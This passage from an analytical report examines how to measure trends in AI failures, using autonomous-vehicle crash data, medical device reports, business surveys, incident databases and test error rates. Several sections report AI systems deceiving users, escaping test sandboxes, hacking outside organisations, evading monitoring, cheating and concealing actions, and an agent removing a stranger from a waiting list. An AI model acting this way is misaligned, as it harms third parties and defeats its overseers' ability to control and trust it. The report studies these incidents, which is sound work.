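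The IIHS study provides a check from outside Waymo. Three researchers read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They counted "maybe" as yes. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

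Insurers, who have their own interest in fewer crashes, fund the IIHS. Two of the study's three authors had worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such comparisons, and the mileage figures came from Waymo. The study had not completed peer review when the institute released it in July 2026.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The sorting does decide the result, because counting all 372 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in the study would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. That would be unfair, since most were minor contacts that a human driver would never report. But the people who sorted the crashes would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 they left out for Waymo's rate to be as high as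 the human rate.

The error appears much smaller when estimated from police records. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the readers judged not worth reporting. Adding back the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes (about 49) raises its rate to 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

Some of the narrower findings are less certain. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, but the margin of error includes no difference. In Austin their crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', based on only two crashes. Nearly half the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because they had no occupants who could be injured. The absence of fatal crashes is also weak evidence of safety, since human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles.

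These results apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and can include every operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Such comparisons can show which kinds of crash are less common, but a fleet with a favourable mix could still crash more often per mile.

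Jang also found problems with the federal data. The driverless or test vehicle was the only one towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Towing is a poor measure of damage, because companies tow a car whenever it cannot resume driving itself. The operators also write the crash descriptions, which may not be neutral even though the law requires the reports. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way.

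### News reports compared with mandatory reports

Researchers can use California's collision reports to test whether a news-based database follows rises and falls in a problem. Abraham and colleagues, whose team included the AI Incident Database's founder, did this in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They compared 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the database with the collisions reported to the California DMV.

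The researchers borrowed their phases from epidemic monitoring. A type of incident may not have appeared yet, or it may be rare, expanding rapidly, or endemic, meaning that it has settled at a steady level. Rare and endemic incidents can also be "mitigated", or under control, which makes six phases. The researchers assigned each month to a phase using rules based on how high the count was compared with its usual level and whether it was rising or falling. They applied these rules separately to the two series and checked how often the phases matched.

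They matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches will occur by chance, just as two people guessing at random will sometimes give the same answer. If each series had the same number of months in each phase but in random order, 9.7% would match. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.062 means that the news-based phases matched the official ones barely more often than chance would predict. The monthly counts were also weakly correlated, at 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The researchers also found five sudden changes in California's reports and three in the database, two of which coincided with changes in California's reports.

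The test is harsher than it looks because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. The phases agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database also includes crashes outside California and Teslas with a driver at the wheel, so the two series measure different things. A smaller flaw is that the paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. The database is still a poor way to measure growth, because a reader who has only the news-based count cannot correct for such differences.

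Knowledge of the industry helped more than the rules did. From the database's entries, the researchers could identify when Cruise's driverless operations in California started and when they ended, in October 2023. Both changes affected how much driving took place. But the researchers already knew this history, so a fairer test would give the entries to experts on another technology and check their conclusions against records those experts had not seen.

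There is no official count of deepfakes to compare with, so nobody can calculate a kappa. The step up that the researchers found in March 2022 could therefore reflect the habits of journalists and editors. The six-phase rules classified the phase after the step as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers used their judgement to change "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because no measure had been shown to reduce deepfakes at a structural level.

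### Surgical robots and AI-enabled devices

US law also requires medical device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used software to analyse these reports from 2000 to 2013. Its co-authors included Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25.

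The FDA received 10,624 reports about robotic surgery in that time, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review. They included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons performed an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations over the same years. From 2007 onwards, the rate of injuries and deaths stayed fairly stable, averaging 83.4 per 100,000 operations.

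Robotic surgery spread quickly during this period, so a stable rate still meant more injured patients. At 83.4 reported injuries or deaths per 100,000 operations, a year with 400,000 operations has about 334.

The average also combines kinds of surgery with very different rates. In one comparison, gynaecology and urology, where robots were most common, had 106.3 adverse events per 100,000 operations, while heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 232.9. If surgeons start using robots for more of the riskier operations, the overall rate will rise even if the robots stay the same. The reports are also incomplete, because manufacturers can report only the malfunctions they hear about. Nor is a report proof that the robot caused the harm.

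Surgical robots of that period were at best a borderline case of AI, because they reproduced the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. The most common faults included pieces of burnt or broken instruments falling into the patient (14.7%) and electrical arcing (10.5%). System and software errors accounted for only 5%. Yampolskiy's 2016 criterion of "intended intelligence" would exclude nearly all of these events.

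Newer devices use AI more directly, for example to find tumours on scans. In August 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* on 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, most often over wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures do not give a failure rate, because a recall can affect one hospital or thousands and the researchers had no count of how often doctors used each device.

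The same gap affects a case that Reuters reported in February 2026 about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Its maker added AI to the system in 2021. In about three years before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The increase deserves investigation, but the reports are unconfirmed, the later period is longer, and there is no public count of operations before and after the change. The company that now owns TruDi said there was no credible evidence linking the AI to any injuries.

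### Newer reporting laws

California has begun collecting data that are closer to a record of AI failures than crash reports are. Autonomous vehicle companies must now also report driving-system failures and stuck vehicles (California DMV, 2026). Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Collision reports must now follow the federal order of June 2025, so the state's long collision series will probably show a break unrelated to safety.

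Laws on general-purpose AI set a much higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model. A false tip on a police website, like the one Claude submitted in Philadelphia, would probably not have to be reported.

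Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act also contains a broader reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems.

Neither law has yet produced a public count that could show a trend. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, and it will combine and anonymise the reports. Neither law requires developers to report how much people use each model, so even a complete count of incidents would not give a failure rate.

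## Surveys, user posts and company records

Laws on incident reporting leave out most of what goes wrong when people use AI at work. A company seldom has to tell a regulator when its chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer or its coding agent deletes a useful file, and journalists seldom hear of such failures. Some of them turn up in surveys of businesses, users' posts and the records of AI companies.

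### Surveys of businesses

The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organisations had experienced an AI incident. The surveys used the OECD's definition, which requires harm or a breach of legal obligations. In both years 8% said yes. The share that didn't know rose from 3% to 5%, so even if all of those organisations had had an incident, the total would have risen only from 11% to 13%.

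Stanford HAI nevertheless describes incidents as increasing, because the affected organisations gave higher numbers in 2025.

| Incidents per affected organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

The share of organisations with three to five incidents rose by 20 percentage points, but the share with ten or more fell. Counting each range at its midpoint, and "10 or more" as 12, gives an average of about 4.3 incidents per organisation in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. By this estimate, the average hardly changed in a year when the AI Incident Database's total rose by 55%.

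The estimate can't distinguish an organisation with 10 incidents from one with 500, because both give the survey's highest answer. The number of affected organisations is also small. If 500 organisations took part each year, 8% would be 40, and a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups of 40 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The survey also has no responses from China.

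BSI, the British standards body, reported a figure more than nine times as high. For its report *The cost of AI failure*, the polling firm FocalData surveyed 1,287 managers and executives in nine countries in August 2026. According to Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026), 75% said their organisation had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and 92% of those reported more than one.

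Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. BSI's definition of a failure included made-up output, wrong information given to customers, inappropriate chatbot replies and agents that did not work as intended. An employee who spots an invented figure in a draft and deletes it has seen a failure in BSI's sense, but nothing the OECD would call an incident.

Wording does not explain all of the difference. Among the BSI respondents who reported a failure, 30% said it had led to a security breach and 28% said it had affected safety. Each of those groups is more than a fifth of the whole sample, well above 8%. The BSI survey was also later, when more companies were using agents, and it included China. BSI sells training and certification for an AI management standard, so it benefits if businesses worry about AI failures.

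Other surveys show how much the wording of the question matters. Sprinto, which sells compliance software, asked about "major" security incidents, according to Business Today's *AI Governance Gap*. Dataiku asked only about agents that broke a company policy and affected the business or a customer, according to TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. IT-Online's *Enterprises fall victim to AI security risks* (2026) describes a DigiCert survey that counted more broadly, combining incidents with vulnerabilities that an organisation had only identified.

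IBM asked executives whether an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* points out that the answers show what companies escalated and are not a representative incident rate. SC Media's *Organizations unprepared for AI incidents despite widespread adoption* reports the highest figure, which comes from the incident-response company CYGNVS and the insurance broker Marsh. *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026), from the software company Paligo, gives results for both wrong answers and their cost.

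| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index and McKinsey | Business leaders outside China | An AI incident as the OECD defines it | 8% |
| Paligo | 411 business leaders | A direct financial loss from AI errors | 14% |
| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | An agent that broke policy, with consequences | 31% |
| Sprinto | Organisations | A major AI security incident | Nearly a third |
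| Paligo | The same 411 leaders | A materially wrong answer or action at least monthly | 70% |
| BSI | 1,287 managers and executives | Any AI failure | 75% |
| DigiCert | Organisations | An incident or an identified vulnerability | 78% |
| IBM | 3,221 executives at large organisations | An incident that reached senior leaders | 80% |
| CYGNVS and Marsh | More than 9,500 responses | An AI incident | 89% |

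Paligo's two rows come from the same respondents, but the share reporting lost money is one-fifth of the share reporting wrong answers. The choice of countries also affects the results. Dataiku's figure was 53% in Britain and 31% overall, so a later survey with a larger share of British respondents would show a rise even if nothing else had changed.

A yes-or-no question is also a poor way to detect exponential growth, because the answer cannot exceed 100%. If failures occurred independently and organisations had m of them a year on average, the share with at least one would be

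1 − e⁻ᵐ

A share of 75% corresponds to an average of about 1.4 failures per organisation. If the average doubled, the share would rise to 94%, and if it doubled again, to 99.6%. Surveys taken before and after the second doubling would therefore show a rise of only about six points. Real failures are more concentrated than in this formula, under which about half of the affected organisations would have had more than one failure, compared with the 92% that BSI found. However concentrated failures are, the share cannot exceed 100%.

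### The Loss of Control Observatory

Surveys depend on what managers have heard about. The Loss of Control Observatory instead collects posts on X from people who have seen an AI system deceive them or act against instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Dalmacija Danas reports that programmers who use AI in their daily work posted most of the cases. In one exception, an Australian gym member's personal AI agent removed someone else from a waiting list to get the member a place in a morning class.

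Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how they reduced 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 to 698 incidents:

1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception, disobedience or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. That left 183,420.
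3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its screenshots and gave it a score out of 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misbehaviour for which an ordinary error was a less likely explanation. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. Software grouped posts about the same event and removed experiments, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases by hand. That left 698 incidents.

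The total is sensitive to the third step, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. If a slightly stricter model had given half of those a 4, the total would have fallen by 37%. Two experts rated 52 posts to test the scoring. They agreed with each other at 0.70 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and the model agreed with their combined ratings at 0.77. On this small sample, the scoring was therefore about as consistent as expert judgement. The scoring can't establish that a screenshot is genuine, and the researchers accept that some reports may be false.

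The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two measures of how much people were posting. Posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. More posting therefore explains only part of the rise, since dividing 4.9 by 1.7 still leaves about 2.9-fold growth.

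Neither comparison corrects for the number of users or the amount of work they give to AI. A programmer who switches from a chatbot to a coding agent may post no more often than before, but the agent can delete files or publish code, which gives the programmer more to report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could come from greater use of agents or from users sharing better evidence. They would need a count of agent sessions to separate these explanations from a change in the models' behaviour, and AI companies have that count but the Observatory does not.

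Later figures do not continue the curve. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, 94% more than in June, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. July's total was still slightly below that of the 32 days to 12 March. News reports accurately described the rise from June as a near doubling, but June had only about 158 incidents, half as many as those 32 days.

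The early growth amounts to doubling about every 52 days. At that pace, July would have had around 2,000 incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives more than 1,600 for the year so far, or 200 to 240 a month, depending on how much of August it includes. If the Observatory kept its method the same, incidents on X jumped during the winter and have since fluctuated without a clear trend.

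The Observatory shows how much news-based databases miss. The OECD's monitor has one entry for the whole July total, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because its software counts news events and the report was a single event. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July, according to Atherton, fewer than half the number the Observatory found on one social network in July alone. Most of the Observatory's cases caused little lasting harm, so editors might reject many of them. But the Observatory's count also omits incidents that users never noticed or never posted about on X.

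### What OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating

AI companies can look for failures that no user has noticed, because they keep records of what their models do. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents". Mills cited unnamed sources, and neither company published a count.

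The headline called these security incidents, but the sources described them much more broadly, as cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. The figure included incidents from both internal tests and real use, and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

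Such a total can be large mainly because the companies run so many tests. Mills reports that they do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests that offered no other way to complete the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. A company that doubled its testing would find twice as many with the same model.

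A narrower search gave a very different number. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic searched its own records for tests in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that it found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. Unlike the Axios figure, this one has a denominator, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. The search also shows that an incident can go unnoticed in a company's records until a competitor's disclosure prompts someone to look.

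Neither number can show growth, because no one has published a comparable count for an earlier period. Future comparisons will be difficult too. On 16 September OpenAI announced that it would report and investigate cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against human intentions, and disclosed six, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Anthropic published its report on Claude's actions on outside websites three weeks later. A list of company disclosures will therefore show a sharp rise in autumn 2026, at least partly because of the new policy.

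### How much goes unreported

Companies have usually disclosed far less. Researchers compared 307 documented AI incidents with US companies' securities filings and could identify only four, or 1.3%, in the filings. This is weak evidence of concealment, since listed companies mainly have to disclose what matters to investors, such as Zillow's $304 million write-down. A chatbot's wrong answer to one airline passenger is too small to qualify. Anyone who used securities filings to count AI failures would therefore miss nearly all of them.

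Many organisations could not fully report their AI failures even if they wanted to. The security company BlackFog commissioned a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers in Britain and the United States, and nearly half said AI had exposed sensitive information at their organisation. Only 48% could produce records of the types of information that had left through AI tools, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*.

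A rough estimate from the McKinsey survey suggests that only a small share of AI incidents is reported. If 8% of 10,000 organisations like those in the survey had an average of 4.4 incidents each, they would have had about 3,500 in 2025. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 worldwide that year, and about half of those were deepfakes, which often involve no organisation that uses AI. Even if all 362 had come from these 10,000 organisations, the database would have included only about a tenth of their incidents. Far more than 10,000 organisations use AI, so the true share could easily be below 1%, though many of the unrecorded incidents would be minor.

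The smaller the share of incidents a database records, the more its total can grow through increased reporting alone. If a database records 1% of incidents and that share rises steadily towards 100%, its total can grow by 55% a year for ten years while the number of incidents each year stays the same. A falling share can also hide real growth. In the invented figures below, failures stay constant in the first case and double every year in the second.

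| Year | Constant failures | Reporting share | Recorded | Doubling failures | Reporting share | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 8% | 800 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20,000 | 4% | 800 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 40,000 | 2% | 800 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 80,000 | 1% | 800 |

More businesses appear to be adopting processes for managing AI incidents. In August 2025, FocalData surveyed more than 850 business leaders in seven countries for BSI. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* reports that only 29% had a process for managing AI incidents and 32% had one for logging problems with AI tools. A year later, 47% had a process for managing incidents, though the comparison is imperfect because the second survey added two countries. If only organisations with such a process kept records, and the number of failures per organisation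 stayed the same, recorded failures would have grown by 62%, slightly more than the AI Incident Database grew in 2025.

The share could also fall. Fear of lawsuits and declining press interest would lower it, and users have fewer chances to notice a mistake when agents work for hours without supervision.

New rules may soon raise the share in Britain. LBC reports that the government is preparing proposals that could require some organisations to monitor their AI agents, notify others affected by an incident and preserve the evidence. The proposals still need consultation and Parliament's approval. If they become law, the number of incidents recorded in Britain will probably jump in the first year. Researchers can measure that jump only if someone keeps counting incidents by the old method alongside the new one.

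## Error rates in tests and the effect of growing use

Even complete reporting would show only how many failures have already happened. Whether to expect the number to keep growing depends on how quickly use of AI grows and how quickly its failure rate changes. AI companies publish some figures on use, and repeated tests give some idea of the failure rate.

### The arithmetic of eventual failure

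Yampolskiy and Spellchecker based their predictions on the rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. If each use independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance that n uses all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one failure becomes almost certain as n grows. In this table, p is again one in a million.

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
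|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 100 million | Almost exactly 100% | 100 |

The number of failures rises in proportion to use. If a system fails about once in a million uses and people use it ten million times every year, it would have about ten failures a year indefinitely. Failures would recur, but the yearly number would not grow.

The rule is not certain even as a prediction of recurrence, because the failure rate may fall. Suppose p starts at one in a million and halves after every million uses. The average number of failures over the system's life is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the chance that it never fails is e⁻², or about 14%. It can also be wrong to assume that uses are independent. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will not fail on the millionth repetition of a question it has already answered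 correctly.

An eventual failure may also be too far away to matter. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an argument, from an analysis of industrial accidents, that an inevitable accident has no practical importance if it would take much longer to occur than the system is expected to operate. For the same reason, the definition of failure that Scott and Yampolskiy borrow from Leveson requires a system to perform only for a specified time. The 2016 paper's claim about security systems has no time limit. It advises anyone whose system has not failed to "just wait longer", so no record of safe operation, however long, could count against it.

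### How fast use is growing

If use grows by a factor of a each year and the failure rate changes by a factor of b, the number of failures changes by a factor of a × b. The number of failures grows exponentially only if a × b stays constant and above 1.

The value of a depends heavily on what one counts as use. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's announced numbers of weekly ChatGPT users. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gives figures for the Gemini app and for tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes.

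| Measure of use | Period | From | To | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | October 2024 to October 2025 | 250 million | 800 million | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT weekly users | October 2025 to autumn 2026 | 800 million | 1.2 billion | 1.5 |
| Gemini app monthly users | May 2025 to May 2026 | 400 million | Over 900 million | 2.3 |
| Gemini app daily requests | May 2025 to May 2026 | Not published | Not published | Over 7 |
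| Google's monthly tokens | May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 trillion | 480 trillion | 49 |
| Google's monthly tokens | May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 trillion | 3,200 trillion | 6.7 |

Growth in the number of users has slowed. ChatGPT gained 550 million weekly users in the first of the two years shown in the table and 400 million in the second. It reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (PYMNTS, 2026). The Gemini app gained 350 million users in the year to October 2026 and passed a billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Its user count grew by a factor of about 1.5 in that year, compared with 2.3 in the year to May.

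Each user is also doing more. Gemini's requests grew sevenfold while its users grew 2.3-fold, so the average user made about three times as many requests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many different tasks. Failures can therefore keep increasing even after the number of users stops growing.

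Token counts are a poorer measure of how many chances AI has to fail. Anthropic (2026) found that more valuable tasks use more tokens, so a rise in tokens may reflect longer tasks rather than more of them. A model that reasons longer before answering also uses more tokens for the same question.

None of the measures that cover two years grew by the same factor in both years. If the failure rate fell by 40% a year and failures otherwise depended only on the number of ChatGPT users, the number of failures would have grown by a factor of 1.9 (3.2 × 0.6) in the first year and shrunk by a tenth in the second. With Gemini's sevenfold growth in requests, the same fall in the failure rate would give about four times as many failures.

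### Tests of factual errors

Estimating b requires giving old and new models the same test. Stanford HAI describes one called KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions about the difference between knowing something and believing it. Models released before May 2024 gave wrong answers to 21% of questions about another person's false belief, and newer ones to 5%. When the user held the false belief, the error rate fell only from 47.5% to 37.4%. So b was about 0.24 for questions about another person's false belief and 0.79 for questions about the user's.

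In OpenAI's own tests on difficult financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer answers containing factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model given to free users, the reduction was 62%. The tests covered hard questions and compared two releases rather than two years. But if the error rate across all of ChatGPT fell by 68% in a year (b = 0.32), 1.5 times as much use would produce about half as many errors, while seven times as much use would produce more than twice as many.

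The two factors also affect each other. With the same update, OpenAI lifted the limit on ordinary text messages for free accounts, so use probably rose as the error rate fell. People are likely to use a system more when it becomes more accurate or cheaper. If halving the failure rate led people to use a system three times as much, the number of failures would rise by 50%.

Newer models are not always more accurate. Invented legal citations, for example, rose again after GPT-4o. A new model can also be worse in ways that a test of facts would miss. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed from its instructions too often, tended to cheat and did not always disclose what it was doing. Testing before release kept those failures from the public, so the failure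 rate in public use can fall even when a newly trained model is less reliable.

### When the test changes

Measured error rates can change because the test has changed, even when the models have not. The AI Index uses a test from the company Vectara that measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. In the 2026 edition, the rates for the top 15 models ranged from 1.8% to 5.4%, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% a year earlier. These ranges alone would suggest that language models had become less accurate.

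Stanford HAI points out that the two sets of models differ. The 2026 list includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and some that it does include, such as Mistral's large model of November 2024, were more than a year old. The higher rates are therefore poor evidence about progress. They would also be poor evidence if the articles or the software that detects false statements had changed.

Researchers can compare results from an old test and a new one by giving both to the same model. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of summaries on the old test and 5% on a harder new one, and its successor makes errors in 4% on the new one. The error rate on the new test fell by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, but someone who had only the first model's old result and the successor's new one would conclude that it had doubled.

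Error rates from different tests also cannot be combined into a trend. On AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer, 26 models had hallucination rates of 22% to 94%. These are far higher than the summarisation rates, mainly because a model must answer from memory or decline to answer, whereas a model writing a summary has the article to work from.

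Faulty test questions also distort measured error rates. In τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, the agent acts as a customer service worker who changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed those tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the same agents' accuracy rose considerably. If a test has wrong answers for 5% of its questions, even a perfect model will appear to fail 5% of the time, and a real drop in the error rate from 2% to 1% will look like a drop from about 7% to 6%.

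### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web searches and other multi-step work. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made some of the agents' tools fail.

One of their measures, outcome consistency, shows whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts at a task, the task's score is

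(2s − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, while four out of five give only 0.36. Consistency remained low in all the models, even though the researchers had turned off randomness in word choice where they could. It is therefore reasonable to treat these agents' failures as a matter of chance, as the formula for eventual failure does.

An overall reliability score, which combined consistency, tolerance of changes and how well an agent's confidence matched its success, improved only slightly in two years. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. The newer models were substantially more accurate, so they failed less often, but the reliability measures deliberately leave accuracy out. For example, an agent that failed every task every time would have perfect outcome consistency.

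The remaining failures are still hard to predict, which matters most when nobody checks the work. A programmer can review code from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but a customer receiving a refund from the same agent has no way to review its work. The most recent models broke the customer service rules less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

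### Better systems and harder tasks

A fixed test measures how much a model has improved at the same tasks, but in real use the tasks people give it change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from its coding agent, Claude Code, to study how long it worked in each turn before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from people trusting the agent with more ambitious work, and not only from better models.

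Newer users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They were still supervising it, but by intervening when something looked wrong instead of approving every step.

Anthropic has also found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks become more complex. A better system can therefore have a higher failure rate in use if people give it harder tasks. In the invented example below, the new system fails half as often on every kind of task.

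| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 5% | 2.5% |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 50% | 25% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 10% | 50% |
| Overall failure rate | 9.5% | 13.75% |

The value of b is 0.5 on a test but 1.45 in use. Both figures are correct, but only the second can be multiplied by growth in use to predict the number of failures.

A system's failure rate can also depend on how experienced its users are. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even with the same model and the same kind of task. An influx of new users can therefore raise the overall failure rate even if the software stays the same. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

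Company records do not show which effect is stronger. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025. Without the starting rate, it is unclear how much the failure rate fell. A rise in success from 20% to 40% cuts the failure rate by a quarter, but a rise from 45% to 90% cuts it by more than four-fifths.

### What different theories predict

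Software engineers have long modelled how failures decline as programmers correct faults. In Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, and programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes one. Suppose a program has 100 faults, each fault causes a failure once in a million uses on average, and use doubles every year.

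| Year | Uses | Expected failures | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 63 | 37 |
| 2 | 2 million | 32 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 million | 5 | Almost none |

Failures fall quickly despite the growth in use, and their total can never exceed 100. The model works less well for AI because a language model's faults are not separate items that programmers can remove one at a time. Training that corrects one behaviour can alter others, and each new version may bring new faults. A failure rate that stays level or rises while developers keep correcting known problems would count against the theory. The return of invented citations in newer models is evidence against it, while the fall in Waymo's crashes per mile supports it.

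Under Perrow's theory of normal accidents, the failure rate of a complex, tightly linked system stops falling before it reaches zero, partly because an added safeguard can interact unexpectedly with other parts. Williams and Yampolskiy give an early example from adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the machinery they control. During long quiet periods, a controller's input varied too little for it to estimate its settings correctly, so the settings drifted until the machinery suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing variation, and the controller became stable again. Simpler controllers, such as thermostats, did not have this problem.

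Under Perrow's theory, failures eventually grow about as fast as use, or faster if people connect more systems together. Yet some organisations run complex, hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident, through constant training, backup systems and a strong safety culture. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile these safety records with the theory, in which safe operation lasts until people have gradually drifted away from the written procedures. The theory does not predict when the next accident will happen, so a few safe years cannot refute it. Better evidence against it would be a failure rate that kept falling towards zero as systems became more complex and more closely connected.

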